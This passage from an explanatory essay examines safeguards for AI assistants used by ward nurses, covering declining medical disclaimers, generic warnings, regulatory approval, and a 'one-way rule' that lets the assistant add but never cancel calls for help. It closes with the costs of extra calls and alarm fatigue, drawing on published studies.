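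Chatbots have largely stopped including disclaimers, which used to be the standard safeguard. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive models 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Across all years, 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 12.6% of answers about mental health included a disclaimer.

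The researchers counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. "See your doctor" didn't count, so an answer that told someone to call an ambulance could be recorded as having no disclaimer. They also queried the models through a programming interface, which leaves out any warning shown on the chatbot's own page.

That printed warning is now the main one users see. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that ChatGPT and Gemini carry lines such as "AI can make mistakes". In an experiment with 500 American adults, they compared such a line with a set of cards that explained particular risks through example conversations. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the generic line and 2.73 with the cards. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to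 rely on AI (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the line, a difference that may be due to chance). Everyone in the comparison group saw the generic line, so the experiment can't show whether the line itself has any effect.

The survey by Denecke and Gabarron also found no consistent effect. Depending on the scenario, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after advice with a disclaimer, and 41% to 88% after advice without one. The scenarios differed in many other ways, and both studies asked members of the public about their attitudes or intentions. Whether disclaimers change what clinicians do remains unknown, but there is little reason for optimism. A nurse already knows that the assistant isn't a doctor, and if a disclaimer did lower her trust, it would presumably make her discount good warnings as well as false reassurance.

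Telling clinicians that an AI tool has official approval might make them less likely to call for help. The US Food and Drug Administration has indicated that AI early warning scores are medical devices under its oversight, and by 2024 it had cleared two general ones, according to Edelson and colleagues. Clearance gives a hospital a reason to prefer one product over another. But in a survey experiment, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, people who read that an AI device had regulatory approval were less likely to say they would want a second opinion (odds ratio 0.63). Reading that a health professional oversaw the device had a similar effect (0.75). A hospital that puts "approved for clinical use" above the assistant's answers should consider whether nurses will think the approval applies to the answer itself.

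The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, proposes two broad remedies for automation bias: helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance, and addressing the mental shortcuts that contribute to the bias. On a ward, a nurse would learn more about the assistant's performance from a figure such as "Of the last 200 patients this assistant was reassuring about, nine needed emergency treatment within a day" than from "AI can make mistakes". To produce that figure, the hospital would have to link the assistant's logs to patients' outcomes, which a staged rollout would require anyway.

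### A one-way rule

A stricter safeguard lets the assistant add a reason to escalate but does not let it cancel a call for help that the hospital's protocol or a worried nurse has triggered.

The software would calculate the early warning score from what the nurse types and show a box marked "I am worried about this patient". If the score reached the threshold for a call or she ticked the box, the answer would begin with an instruction to call and would contain no advice to wait. She could still ask about likely causes while the doctor was on the way.

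The Toronto figures support the rule, since calling for help when either the clinician was worried or the model gave a warning did better than following the model alone. A systematic review, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, also found that nurses often describe worry before the vital signs change. But the studies it covers were retrospective, and once a patient has collapsed, it is easier to remember having been worried.

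The rule controls only what the assistant writes, so a nurse might still be reassured by a list of common causes. It also doesn't help a patient who scores 3 if the nurse is uneasy but doesn't tick the box. If a colleague uses an earlier answer from the assistant to overrule her, software can't help, though in England she could call the Martha's Rule helpline.

People could still cancel calls, and they often do. Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, studied a chart at the Royal Adelaide Hospital on which staff could record that an abnormal reading did not require a call. Over the hospital stays of 206 patients, 3,440 readings met the criteria for calling a senior nurse, the patient's own team or the emergency team. Staff had cancelled the call for 31% of these readings, and for 42% of those that required the emergency team. They made no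 call for 72% of the readings where the call had not been cancelled.

Breathing rates like the invented patient's were especially unlikely to lead to a call. Calls were made for 38 of 422 readings between 21 and 25 breaths a minute, and for 26 of 122 readings between 26 and 30.

Many of the cancellations were probably sensible. They were more common among patients who died, but 28 of those 29 patients had an order not to attempt resuscitation. But an assistant could make careless cancellations easier by supplying a plausible reason for each one. A hospital with a one-way rule should therefore require a named person to cancel the call and give their own reason.

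### What the extra calls cost

The main objection to the rule is that it discards correct reassurance. In the earlier threshold model, with 1,000 patients at 20% risk, calling about everyone is worse than following an assistant with 80% sensitivity by the equivalent of 280 needless calls. If the assistant's sensitivity is only 50%, calling about everyone is better by 260. The objection gets stronger as assistants improve. If the newer models were as accurate on wards as the weakest of them was on the ChatGPT Health vignettes (94% of emergencies caught, 28% false alarms), the rule would be worse than following them by about 470. Those vignettes included only four clear emergencies, so a hospital shouldn't rely on that estimate yet, but it can't assume that the rule will always be worth having.

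The burden also depends on which calls the rule protects. The table converts three sets of published figures to a ward with 24 beds.

| What triggers the call or alarm | Number per day | How many were justified |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse's strong worry, or a lesser worry with a request for a bedside visit (Mayo Clinic) | 1.1 | Reviewers confirmed 77% |
| Adding "any single measurement scoring 3" to a score for older patients | 1.5 more | About 1 in 14 |
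| Every call the Adelaide chart required, staff had not cancelled and nobody made | 14 more | Unknown |

The first row comes from the study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues. By the same conversion, reviewers would reject only about one of these worries every four days. The second row comes from *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, in which the extra criterion caught one more true event every ten days and produced about 13 false alarms in the same period. The criterion does more harm than good if a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless call, but more good than harm if a missed case is more than 13 times as bad. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies defined a justified call differently. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that protecting a worried nurse's call leads to far fewer needless calls than enforcing every low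 threshold.

Most of the 14 missing calls in Adelaide would have gone to a senior nurse on the ward. Calls to emergency teams take more staff time. *Emergency critical care*, a review, cites a Portuguese study in which the team spent a median of 35 minutes with each patient, and Flabouris and colleagues cite medians of 17 to 20 minutes elsewhere. *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System* reports that nurses and physicians in focus groups said the system had increased their workload, often without extra resources. Clinicians may be less willing to use it after hours, when there are fewer staff.

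Needless calls are easy to overcount, though. Sørensen and Petersen (2015), in *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system*, followed up emergency team calls at a Danish hospital, excluding patients who already had limits on their treatment. Only 32% of the calls led to a transfer to intensive care, and in 53% the patient stayed on the ward. But more than half of those who stayed no longer met the calling criteria a day later. Some would have improved anyway, but others presumably improved because the team came.

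Too many calls could also undermine the rule by causing alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so many alarms are false. Intensive care nurses consistently describe alarms as excessive and say they erode trust in the monitoring, according to *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on AI in critical care. The Adelaide figures fit this pattern. Staff failed to make 78% of the uncancelled calls to a senior nurse, which were by far the most numerous, but only 40% of those to the emergency team. Fatigue is one explanation, but staff may have judged, often correctly, that the milder readings mattered less.

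*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit recalculates each patient's score six times a day. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and about five are false if only 20% are correct. A unit willing to accept two alerts a day, with at least one in three correct, would need a model that raises an alert for no more than 1.7% of scores.

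A hospital could set a similar limit on the calls an assistant adds on its own. The limit shouldn't apply to calls triggered by a nurse's worry, which are few and usually justified, or to calls that the protocol sends to the emergency team. Milder readings create most of the burden, so the hospital could let a senior nurse cancel those calls after seeing the patient. If its records later showed that the assistant's reassurance about such patients was nearly always right, the hospital could relax the rule for them.
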